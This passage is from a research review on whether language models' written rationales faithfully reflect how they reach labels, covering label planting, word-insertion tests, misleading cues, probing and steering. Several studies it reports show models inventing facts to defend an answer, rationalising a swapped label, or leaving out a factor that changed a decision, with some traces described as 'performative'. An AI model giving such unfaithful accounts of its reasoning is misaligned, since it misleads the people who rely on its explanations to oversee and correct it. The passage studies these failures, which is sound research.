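Smaller models from 2024 also tended not to take back wrong answers. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that a model contradicted when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give another birthplace when asked where she was born. They then had the model continue writing after its wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26 per cent of these answers on one set of questions and 15 per cent on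 another. Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B took back between 1.5 and 13 per cent.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers, to tell true statements from false ones. When the probe classified an answer as true, the model tended not to retract it, even if its replies to separate questions contradicted it. Shifting the internal numbers toward "false" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, while they retracted almost none when the numbers were shifted toward "true". Yang and Jia did not study reasoning-trained models, which they note often retract answers.

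A model is more likely to overturn its written answer when that answer is plainly wrong. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then give a final answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. In an easier test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5 per cent of the time. Borderline comments are more like the latitude questions, since neither label is obviously wrong.

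### Planting a label

A more direct test is to change the label and see whether the reasons change too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain the choice, then falsely told each model that it had preferred the other reply and asked for more detail. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred reply B because it moved the conversation towards practical steps. After being told it had preferred reply A, it praised A as focused and clear, and criticised B for going off on a confusing tangent.

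Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. When the first turn contained only a label, acceptance rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models almost never accepted the false choice in either condition, and in one model acceptance fell. Reasons already in the text therefore seem to make some models less likely to accept a swapped label. A decide-then-explain model has only the label when it begins its rationale, although normally nobody contradicts that label.

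People are prone to the same mistake. Wu also had 50 people choose between replies and then showed them one they had not chosen as if it were their choice. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and some justified the swapped reply as their own choice.

Information other than the verdict may bend the reasons too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, planted labels saying whether a language model or an older kind of software had written each of two summaries. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged which summary was better. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. There were five conditions:

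- Blind: the judge saw no authorship labels.
- Truth: it saw the correct labels.
- Flip: it saw the labels swapped.
- Placebo: it saw credible-looking badges that carried no information.
- Reveal-after: it judged with swapped labels, then saw the correct ones and judged again.

The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in the reveal-after condition, under three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second added a list of criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. The third made the judge quote evidence for each criterion, score the summaries from those quotations alone, and then decide.

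| Judge | Verdict and explanation | With criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Tapwal and colleagues meant the second prompt to make the judge reason before deciding. But its printed output format puts the "verdict" field before the "explanation" field, as in the first prompt, which may be why the two columns are so similar. The evidence-first prompt made verdicts much steadier, partly because it produced so many ties, which left few preferences to revise. Under the blind condition, it produced ties in 82 to 94 per cent of comparisons, while the first prompt produced none.

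Even when the verdict stayed the same as in the blind condition, the explanation changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the authorship labels caused the judges to rewrite much of their explanations without changing the verdict.

That figure is hard to believe. The scale is (1 − cos) / 2, where cos is the similarity between two texts after software has turned each into a list of numbers. A change of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, but two explanations of the same comparison would normally have a positive similarity. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with extra words instead, the change was only 0.14 to 0.18 for the first prompt. Mistral's verdicts are also odd. It chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with either the correct or the swapped labels, yet it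 changed 76 per cent of its verdicts in the reveal-after condition.

The effect was smaller on a separate measure. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43 per cent of Mistral's explanations and 25 to 35 per cent of Llama's used wording that matched the planted label, compared with 10 per cent or less for the other three judges. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that outside information can change a rationale without changing the verdict, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

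### When the label is correct

A correct label may change the reasons little, because the model would have given much the same ones anyway. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence. The task was to judge whether an image persuasively conveys a message, such as "Make coffee at home". The researchers had four large models write rationales with the correct label in the prompt, then trained smaller models on those rationales. To check the rationales, they also had the same large models choose a label themselves and explain it, and compared the results.

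| Measure | What it compares | Average similarity, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | Overall meaning of the two texts | 91.6 |
| BERTScore | Meaning, word by word | 91.8 |
| BERTScore, rescaled | The same, with zero set near the score for unrelated texts | 51.4 |
| ROUGE-L | Words that appear in the same order | 40.3 |

The two highest scores can't show on their own that the label made almost no difference, because any two texts about the same image will mention the same things and so look similar even if they disagree. For the parking comment, "The comment calls the driver an idiot and is a personal attack" and "The comment calls the driver an idiot but is not a personal attack" reach opposite conclusions but share 10 of their 13 different words, a Jaccard overlap of 0.77. Interpreting a score of 92 requires knowing how rationales for opposite labels score.

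The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues kept only cases where the model had picked the correct label by itself, so both rationales explained the same label. Suppose a model would call an image persuasive with probability 0.95, and all the terms come from one joint distribution. Then

P(e | x) = 0.95 · P(e | x, persuasive) + 0.05 · P(e | x, unpersuasive)

Supplying the label "persuasive" cannot change the probability of any rationale by more than 0.05, even if the two labels lead to completely different reasons. Once the researcher drops the cases where the model chose "unpersuasive", both sets of rationales come from P(e | x, persuasive) and can differ only because of chance and prompt wording. The two sets should therefore be very similar whether or not the label affects the reasons.

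Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out after-the-fact justification because they restricted the cases in this way. Their result is still somewhat reassuring about training data with correct labels. But a classifier in use also produces wrong labels, and Shi and colleagues found that a wrong label made a model misread the text to fit the label.

A forum could test this by running the model twice on each of its comments, forcing it to write "remove" in one run and "keep" in the other, followed each time by a rationale. Moderators who did not know which label the model had chosen without forcing would rate both rationales. If they found both equally convincing, a convincing rationale would give a user little reason to trust the label.

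### Does putting the reasons first avoid the problem?

When a model gives its reasons first, it has not yet written a label to justify. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models made no mistakes on the senator questions, and error rates fell to 10 per cent or less for prime numbers and 30 per cent or less for flights. But about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained false claims of the same kind. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then based its next step on the nonexistent flight.

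An early reason can therefore bend the reasons that follow, as an early label does. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models, which stated false facts partway through their reasoning but got the same facts right when asked about them separately. *TuringSpace* (2026) traced failures on visual puzzles to a single wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. That belief appeared within the first two steps in 68 per cent of attempts. The models later tended to invent evidence for it, even after working out a correct alternative.

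Larger models are not necessarily less prone to this. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. A false claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in an 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model made fewer false claims overall. Such errors have less room to build up in a two-sentence rationale.

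A model may also lean towards a label before it writes anything. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) treats this lean as a prior belief, b, so explain-then-decide becomes P(e | x, b) · P(y | x, b, e). The belief can influence which reasons the model writes and how it interprets them when it chooses the label.

Lee and colleagues' smaller models show what this might look like. Before training, all four called too many images persuasive when they gave only a label. Writing reasons first did not fix this. They still labelled 77 to 94 per cent of the persuasive images correctly, but only 51 to 58 per cent of the images they called persuasive actually were. For "Make coffee at home", one model cited a coffee machine that was in the picture as proof that the image was persuasive, and labelled it persuasive, but human raters disagreed.

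Training these models on better rationales made them more accurate, but a rationale that looked sound was still not a good sign that the label was right. After training, 74 to 81 per cent of their wrong labels came with a rationale that matched the image and supported the label, compared with 72 to 83 per cent of their right ones. Checking facts had exposed most of InstructGPT's wrong answers about invented people, but here true details could support either label. Researchers have to alter the reasons or the input, or look inside the model, to find out whether a rationale produced the label or followed from a label the model already favoured.

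## Which order gives more faithful reasons?

Neither order reliably gives more faithful reasons. In the largest comparison, which covered 75 models, writing the rationale before the label did not make it more faithful. In a smaller study of Persian text, rationales written after the label scored better on most measures, although the prompts may have favoured them.

The answer also depends on which of Siegel and colleagues' two kinds of faithfulness is meant. A rationale can be causally faithful only if it is written before the label, but it can be explanatorily faithful in either position by mentioning the factors that influenced the label.

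### Why reasons written first can still be unfaithful

The usual argument for explain-then-decide is that the rationale must show how the model reached the label, because the model computes the label from the text before it, including the rationale. For this reason, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, expected rationales written before the label to reveal more about a model's decisions.

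The argument holds only if the label depends on the rationale. But the comment is still in the model's context when it writes the label, and the model might write "remove" regardless of the reasons it has just given. The argument also doesn't account for what led the model to write that rationale.

Suppose a model reads the parking comment and writes, "The comment addresses the driver directly, so it is a personal attack," followed by "remove". If someone replaced that rationale with "This is a general complaint", the model would write "keep". The rationale is causally faithful because the label depends on it. But suppose that without the word "idiot" the model would have called the comment a general complaint and kept it, even though the second sentence still addresses the driver. Then "idiot" changed the label by changing the rationale, yet the word does not appear in the rationale. A decide-then-explain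 model that wrote "Remove. The comment contains the word 'idiot'" could be giving the real cause, even though its label did not depend on that explanation.

Siegel and colleagues report a real case of this. Qwen 2.5 72B was asked to give its reasons and then pick which of two sentences violates common sense. The sentences were "She purchased four supermarket tickets" and "She purchased four thether tickets" ("thether" is a misspelling of "theater"). Its explanation was that supermarket tickets could be vouchers but "thether" is not a word, and it chose the second sentence. The researchers then changed the first sentence to "She irritably purchased four supermarket tickets". This time its explanation was that supermarket tickets do not exist and "thether" was a typing error, and it chose the first sentence. The label followed from the reasons both times, but the new reasons did not mention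 "irritably", the only word added.

### Early evidence from chain of thought

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that reasoning written before an answer can leave out what influenced that answer. The researchers put misleading cues in the prompts they gave to models of that time. In one version, the correct answer to every solved example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and their reasoning supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

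In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the model's reasoning instead of the question, cutting it short or inserting a mistake before the model answered. The answer often changed on some tasks but mostly stayed the same on others, which suggests that the model was making little use of its reasoning in those cases.

These results show that reasons-first rationales can fail. They do not show that rationales written after the label do any better.

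The test with misleading cues is also less useful now. In a LessWrong post, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue does not change the answer, a faithful rationale has no influence to mention. Ignoring the cues makes a model harder to mislead, but does not show whether its rationales are faithful on ordinary inputs.

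### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a test that works without misleading cues and in either order. It has three steps:

1. The model labels a text.
2. Software inserts one word, and the model labels the new text and writes a rationale.
3. If the label has changed, the software checks whether the rationale mentions the inserted word.

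For example, given a text about three people in costumes playing musical instruments, Yi 1.5 9B correctly answered that "The people are in costume and playing music" followed from it. When "playing music" was changed to "playing heartwarming music", the model changed its label to "neutral", and its rationale was that the text does not describe the music as heartwarming. That rationale passes the test, unlike the one about supermarket tickets.

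The score is the share of label-changing words that the rationales mention:

plain score = P(rationale mentions the word | the word changed the label)

A model can get a perfect score by copying out the whole input as its rationale. The copy always contains the inserted word, but it doesn't show which words mattered. Long rationales have a smaller advantage of the same kind because they mention more of the input.

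The remedy is to count how often rationales mention words that did not change the label. In a hypothetical example, a researcher makes 1,000 word insertions, and 50 of them change the label. The rationales mention the inserted word in 30 of those 50 cases and in 190 of the other 950.

| | Label changed | Label unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the word | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Rationale does not mention it | 20 | 760 | 780 |
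| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the label changed and whether the rationale mentions the word. It is 1 if the rationales mention exactly the words that changed the label, and 0 if there is no relationship:

φ = (30 × 760 − 190 × 20) / √(220 × 780 × 50 × 950) = 19,000 / 90,283 ≈ 0.21

The plain score for the same rationales is 0.60. Another model that copied out almost all of every input might mention 49 of the 50 words that mattered and 931 of the 950 that didn't. Its plain score would be higher, at 0.98, but its phi would be 0, because it would mention 98 per cent of the words in both groups.

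The rationales mention 60 per cent of the important words and only 20 per cent of the others, but phi is just 0.21 because so few insertions changed the label. If 500 of the 1,000 had changed it, the same two rates would give a phi of 0.41. If inserted words change the label more often in one order than in the other, phi can differ between the orders even though the rationales are equally selective. The two rates are therefore worth comparing as well as phi.

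An earlier version of the correlation test used how much the label's probability changed, but that probability is not available for many commercial models. Siegel and colleagues proposed the phi version because it needs only the written output. Across their experiments, phi accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the older correlation score, while the plain score accounted for 6 per cent. A model's rank on the plain score would therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on the correlation score.

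### Seventy-five models in both orders

Siegel and colleagues ran this test in both orders on 75 models. Of these, 34 were trained only to continue text, and 41 were also trained to follow instructions. Sixty-eight had downloadable weights and between half a billion and 110 billion parameters. The other seven were commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

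The experiments used three datasets: Camburu and colleagues' sentence pairs, commonsense questions with five possible answers, and pairs of sentences in which one violates common sense. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the examples. Because many random insertions produce nonsense, they had a language model rate how natural each one sounded and kept the most natural 5 per cent. They then tested 20,000 insertions in each dataset, using greedy decoding so that chance would not change the labels.

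On average, reasons-first rationales were no more faithful than label-first ones, and giving reasons first usually did not improve accuracy. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the two results may be connected. If a model can choose the right label without writing anything first, the label may not depend much on the rationale, even when the rationale comes first.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since all three datasets involve fairly quick judgements about language or common sense. A better test would include problems that the model can solve only by writing out the steps. The averages could also hide opposite effects in different models or datasets.

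Still, the result counts against the usual argument, because one might expect this test to favour explain-then-decide. If an inserted word stands out, as "heartwarming" did, a model that explains first can discuss the word and then change its label because of that discussion. If this happened often enough, it should have raised the scores for explain-then-decide.

Length had a clearer effect than order. Human-written rationales were shorter than the models' own on two datasets and longer on the third. Models that imitated the human rationales mentioned fewer inserted words on the first two datasets and more on the third, whether or not those words had changed the label. So if a prompt produces longer rationales in one order, that order will get a better plain score. To account for this, Siegel and colleagues asked instruction-following models for rationales of several lengths, from "very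 concise" to "very comprehensive", and compared the whole range.

Within each family, larger models were more faithful, mentioning more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that didn't. But Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could do this without reporting on its own decision. If there is one natural way to solve a problem, a model that solves it that way and has learned to write humanlike reasons will usually name the right factors. A moderation team has a problem when the model decides some other way, for example when it removes a comment because of the writer's dialect but gives the reason a moderator would expect.

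The test also counts "this word is irrelevant" as a mention of the word, but doesn't count a synonym. It can miss a reason when there are several. If a comment already contains two insults, adding a third will probably not change the label, even if the model would have removed the comment for the third insult alone.

### Emotions in Persian

The second comparison used quoted words as explanations instead of sentences. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) had four models sort 300 Persian texts into six emotions, such as anger and fear, and list the five words that most influenced each choice. The models did these two steps in both orders.

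The researchers then replaced all five words with a placeholder and asked the model for the emotion again. If the words mattered, the label should often change. They also showed the model only the five words, which should rarely change the label if those words were enough to produce it. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

| Model | Words removed, label first | Words removed, reasons first | Only the words kept, label first | Only the words kept, reasons first |
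|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 31.7 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.3 | 43.0 | 24.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 27.0 | 29.3 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

A faithful list should give high numbers in the first pair of columns and low numbers in the second. By that standard, the label-first lists did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, whose label changed more often when the researchers removed the words it had listed before choosing a label than when they removed the words it had listed afterward.

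The researchers also used token probabilities to measure how far the model's confidence fell in each test. With only the five words left, confidence fell less for label-first lists in three of the four models before a correction for overconfidence, and in all four after it. The results for removing the words are less clear, because the correction reversed them. Confidence fell more for label-first lists in three of the four models before the correction, but more for reasons-first lists in three of the four after it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction changed the average fall from 47.1 to 17.8 points with the label first, and from 40.0 to 24.4 with reasons first. The researchers fitted a separate correction for each model and order, so this measure partly reflects the correction, unlike the percentages in the table.

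Mehrazar and colleagues conclude that deciding first generally gives more faithful explanations. They believe this agrees with Huang and colleagues' study of English film reviews, although neither order was clearly more faithful in that study.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. The prompt for listing words without a label refers to words that "contributed to this classification" before the model has classified anything, and it doesn't name the six emotions. When the label comes first, the model has already been given the emotions and chosen one, so it can pick words that relate to that emotion. A fairer reasons-first prompt would name the emotions at the start.

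The follow-up prompts ask only for an emotion, which is closer to the label-first condition than to the reasons-first one. Some reasons-first labels may also have changed because the model no longer listed words before choosing, which could have inflated the last column of the table. This cannot explain why removing the words changed fewer reasons-first labels than label-first ones in three of the four models, because it should have raised those reasons-first numbers too.

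The label-first lists also shared more words with lists from 25 Persian speakers. This overlap makes them more plausible, but it is not evidence that they are more faithful, because people and models may rely on different words.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

A useful rationale should also help a reader predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues built a test on this idea. In one example, GPT-4 answered that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

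In the test, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question and explained the answer, and a language model wrote related questions. Human annotators read the explanation and worked out which answer it implied for each one, skipping questions where it implied none. Precision is the share of these inferences that matched the model's real answers:

precision = inferred answers that match the model's answers / all inferred answers

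Precision was about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected, rationales written before the answer were not substantially better than those written after it. Precision was also unrelated to how correct and coherent people found a rationale, which is another reason not to substitute plausibility for faithfulness.

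The test can detect bad rationales. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. A convincing rationale for that answer would therefore mislead a reader about the model's other decisions.

Precision alone does not show how much the rationale helped, since a reader might have predicted the answers without it. To measure this, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had judges predict a model's follow-up answers twice, first from its original answer alone and then with its rationale as well. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the judges were two other language models. The table gives the average improvement in accuracy, in percentage points.

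| Judge | Reasons written first | Reasons written after |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Stronger | 14.9 | 15.6 |

The order made a difference of about one point, compared with more than 15 for the choice of judge. Some of the improvement with rationales may come from judges being more willing to guess. They could decline to predict an answer, and on one set of yes-or-no questions the weaker judge was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without a rationale. Greater willingness to guess would affect both orders, so it does not change the main result. Hong and Roth also tested people on a smaller set of GPT-4's rationales, which improved their predictions too.

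### Newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of this kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on moral dilemmas and on yes-or-no predictions about patients, employees and bank customers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted how each model would answer a similar question. For most of the datasets, that question used a real record that differed from the original in one or two details, such as the patient's age.

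They measured how much of the gap between the predictors' accuracy and perfect accuracy the rationale closed:

gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without the rationale and 82.05 per cent with it. Their error rate therefore fell from 27.5 to 17.95 per cent, a reduction of about 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

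Mayne and colleagues varied the order at random and reported the two orders together, so their results cannot show which is better. The results do suggest that rationales from recent models carry some information about how the models decide, but it is unclear how much of that information comes from the models' knowledge of themselves.

The researchers replaced each rationale with one for the same answer from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gain fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Rationales from another family therefore preserved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. Most of the help to predictors seems to come from reasons any capable model would give for the answer, and only a small part from anything specific to the model that made the decision.

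Some rationales made predictions worse. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the rationale. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Newer models may ignore a note about what a professor thinks, but their explanations can still omit a factor that changes the decision.

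The gain also varied by subject. It averaged 43 per cent for predicting diabetes and 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where several models' rationales produced a net loss. Content moderation often involves moral judgement, so rationales may be less informative there than in predicting diabetes.

Unsteady labels also lower the score, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next. For Qwen3 32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 78 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent they measured. In Yorke's experiment, verdicts were less steady when the judge reasoned first. If that is true more generally, explain-then-decide would have a lower maximum score on this test, even if its rationales were just as good.

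Mayne and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on explanatory faithfulness. They accept that rationales tend to be more faithful when the label depends on them, but expect labels to depend on them less often as models become able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Causal faithfulness still matters to anyone who wants to correct a decision by correcting the reasons. If a moderator deletes a false claim from a rationale and has the model choose the label again, the correction will help only if the label depends on the rationale.

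## Has the model settled on a label before it writes any reasons?

The model has often settled on a label before it writes any reasons, at least when the question is easy. Researchers can often predict the answer from the model's internal state at that point, and can sometimes change the answer by altering that state. On harder questions, and in at least one yes-or-no task, the answer seems to form while the model is writing.

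If a model has settled on "remove" before it writes anything about the parking comment, explain-then-decide differs from decide-then-explain only in printing the label last. The label may bias the rationale just as a label written first would. The rationale can't change the label, so it lacks causal faithfulness, though it could still have explanatory faithfulness.

### Probes and steering

The probe that Yang and Jia trained read a model's internal numbers, which are called activations. The model computes a long list of them for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists, h, by a weight and adds up the results:

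score = w · h + b

To look for an early label, researchers run the model on many inputs, record the activations just before the reasons begin, and note which label the model eventually gives. They choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates the two labels, then test the probe on new inputs. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "remove" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "keep" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

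A high AUC does not prove that the label is settled. Suppose a model writes "remove" 90 per cent of the time for half the comments and 10 per cent of the time for the other half, depending on which reasons it happens to write. A probe that detects only which half a comment belongs to has an AUC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.90

Yet two runs on the same comment would give different labels 18 per cent of the time. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the activations before the model writes its reasons are the same on every run, so no probe of them could predict which runs would produce the other label.

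A probe may also pick up a feature of the comment, such as a swear word, that usually leads to a certain label. Careful studies therefore include a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words of the input but not the activations.

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations can affect the label. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of that direction:

h′ = h + αv

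Here v usually points from the average activations for one label to the average for the other, and α sets the strength. If steering along v changes the label much more often than steering along a random direction of the same length, then v can influence the label. This does not show that the model normally uses v to choose a label, because strong steering could disrupt its reasoning or directly change the probability of the word "remove". If steering fails to change the label, that is only weak evidence that the model has not settled on one, since it may represent the label in a form that v does not capture.

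Probing and steering can give different results. In a study of medical errors, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that using both is a stronger test than using either alone.

### Four kinds of yes-or-no question

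*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used both tests on its five small models, none of which had been trained for reasoning. The probe used the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

| Task | Question | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Anachronisms | Does this sentence put something in the wrong period? | 0.99–1.00 |
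| Sport | Is this sentence plausible? | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logic | Does this conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 |

The social questions are the most like moderation, and the probe predicted those answers almost perfectly. It did worst on logic, where reasoning first tended to improve accuracy most. This pattern does not hold between models. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on the logic questions, more than any other model, but its answers to them were the easiest to predict.

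A model's answer may be easy to change even if it is easy to predict. A misleading rationale changed 52 to 78 per cent of the models' correct answers on anachronisms, compared with 10 to 38 per cent on social situations.

On every task, steering changed answers more often than random directions did. Sometimes the model then invented a fact to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated the facts correctly and gave an answer that contradicted them. For example, one model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that statement implausible. In those cases, the steering must have changed the answer other than through the written reasons.

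Most of the steered replies were less coherent than these examples. The researchers had a language model sort a random 200 of those in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It found 47 with false facts but a valid conclusion, 40 with true facts but an invalid conclusion, and 108 with both faults. More than half therefore look more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of an answer already chosen. The researchers also steered the tokens of the final answer, so some of the changed answers may not have involved an earlier decision.

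They repeated the tests on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning-trained model from OpenAI. The probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suspect that reasoning-trained models work out more of the answer in the reasoning trace.

### Whether to use a tool

Other reasoning-trained models showed stronger signs of an early decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 for both models on both test sets, When2Call and BFCL, before the first token of the reasoning trace. The AUC dropped early in the trace and then recovered. The predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

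This decision may often be obvious from the prompt, because the tests include requests that none of the available tools can handle. The steering results are therefore more informative. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, based on 100 decisions per cell.

| Model | Test set | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
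| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. As a check, Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and this changed no decisions.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. The model normally replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, the model again wrote in its trace that the tool only changed the volume, but then decided to respond by setting the volume to 100.

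Two language models classified how the traces changed. They agreed on 161 cases in which steering had added a tool call. In 156 of them, the steered model either made up something the user had not said or dismissed a problem it had just raised. When steering removed a tool call, the model rarely did either. In 61 of those 88 cases, it mostly hesitated at length or wavered between the options.

The reasoning may also have helped to change the decision. The same steering added tool calls in 62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases with the reasoning trace on, and in 29 per cent when Esakkiraja and colleagues switched it off. The trace should have made little difference if the steering had just replaced one finished decision with another. However, a longer reply also gives the steering more tokens to act on, which could explain some of the gap.

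### Easier and harder questions

Difficulty seems to matter a great deal. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems. They stopped the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

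- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

Ordinary linear probes did no better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token.

On the easier exam, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader caught up later. On the science problems, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A value of 0 means that both rose at the same rate.

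| Model | Easier exam | Science problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call a trace "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in text after it has become confident of its answer. The gap does not prove this in any single case, because the reader could decline to name an answer until the trace pointed to one. A model that honestly checked each option before naming its choice would produce a similar gap.

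Even on the easier exam, the model often had not settled on an answer at the start. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces. In the rest, the model reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often per step. On one question about Python, the probe's confidence reached 90 per cent for an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. The model then considered the version in the question, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

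Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at problems where reasoning improved the answer. They forced the model to answer after each sentence of its trace and found that it usually settled on its final answer in a single step. A Gemma 4 model reached that step 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B reached it at 43 to 68 per cent. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problem. A model can therefore need some of its reasoning to reach an answer and still write a long stretch after the answer has settled.

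### When a probe detects the next word

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles whose rationales name several possible answers. They placed probes just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the model had not yet named its final answer. One probe predicted the next name and another the final answer. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with the chance level in brackets.

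| Model | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) |

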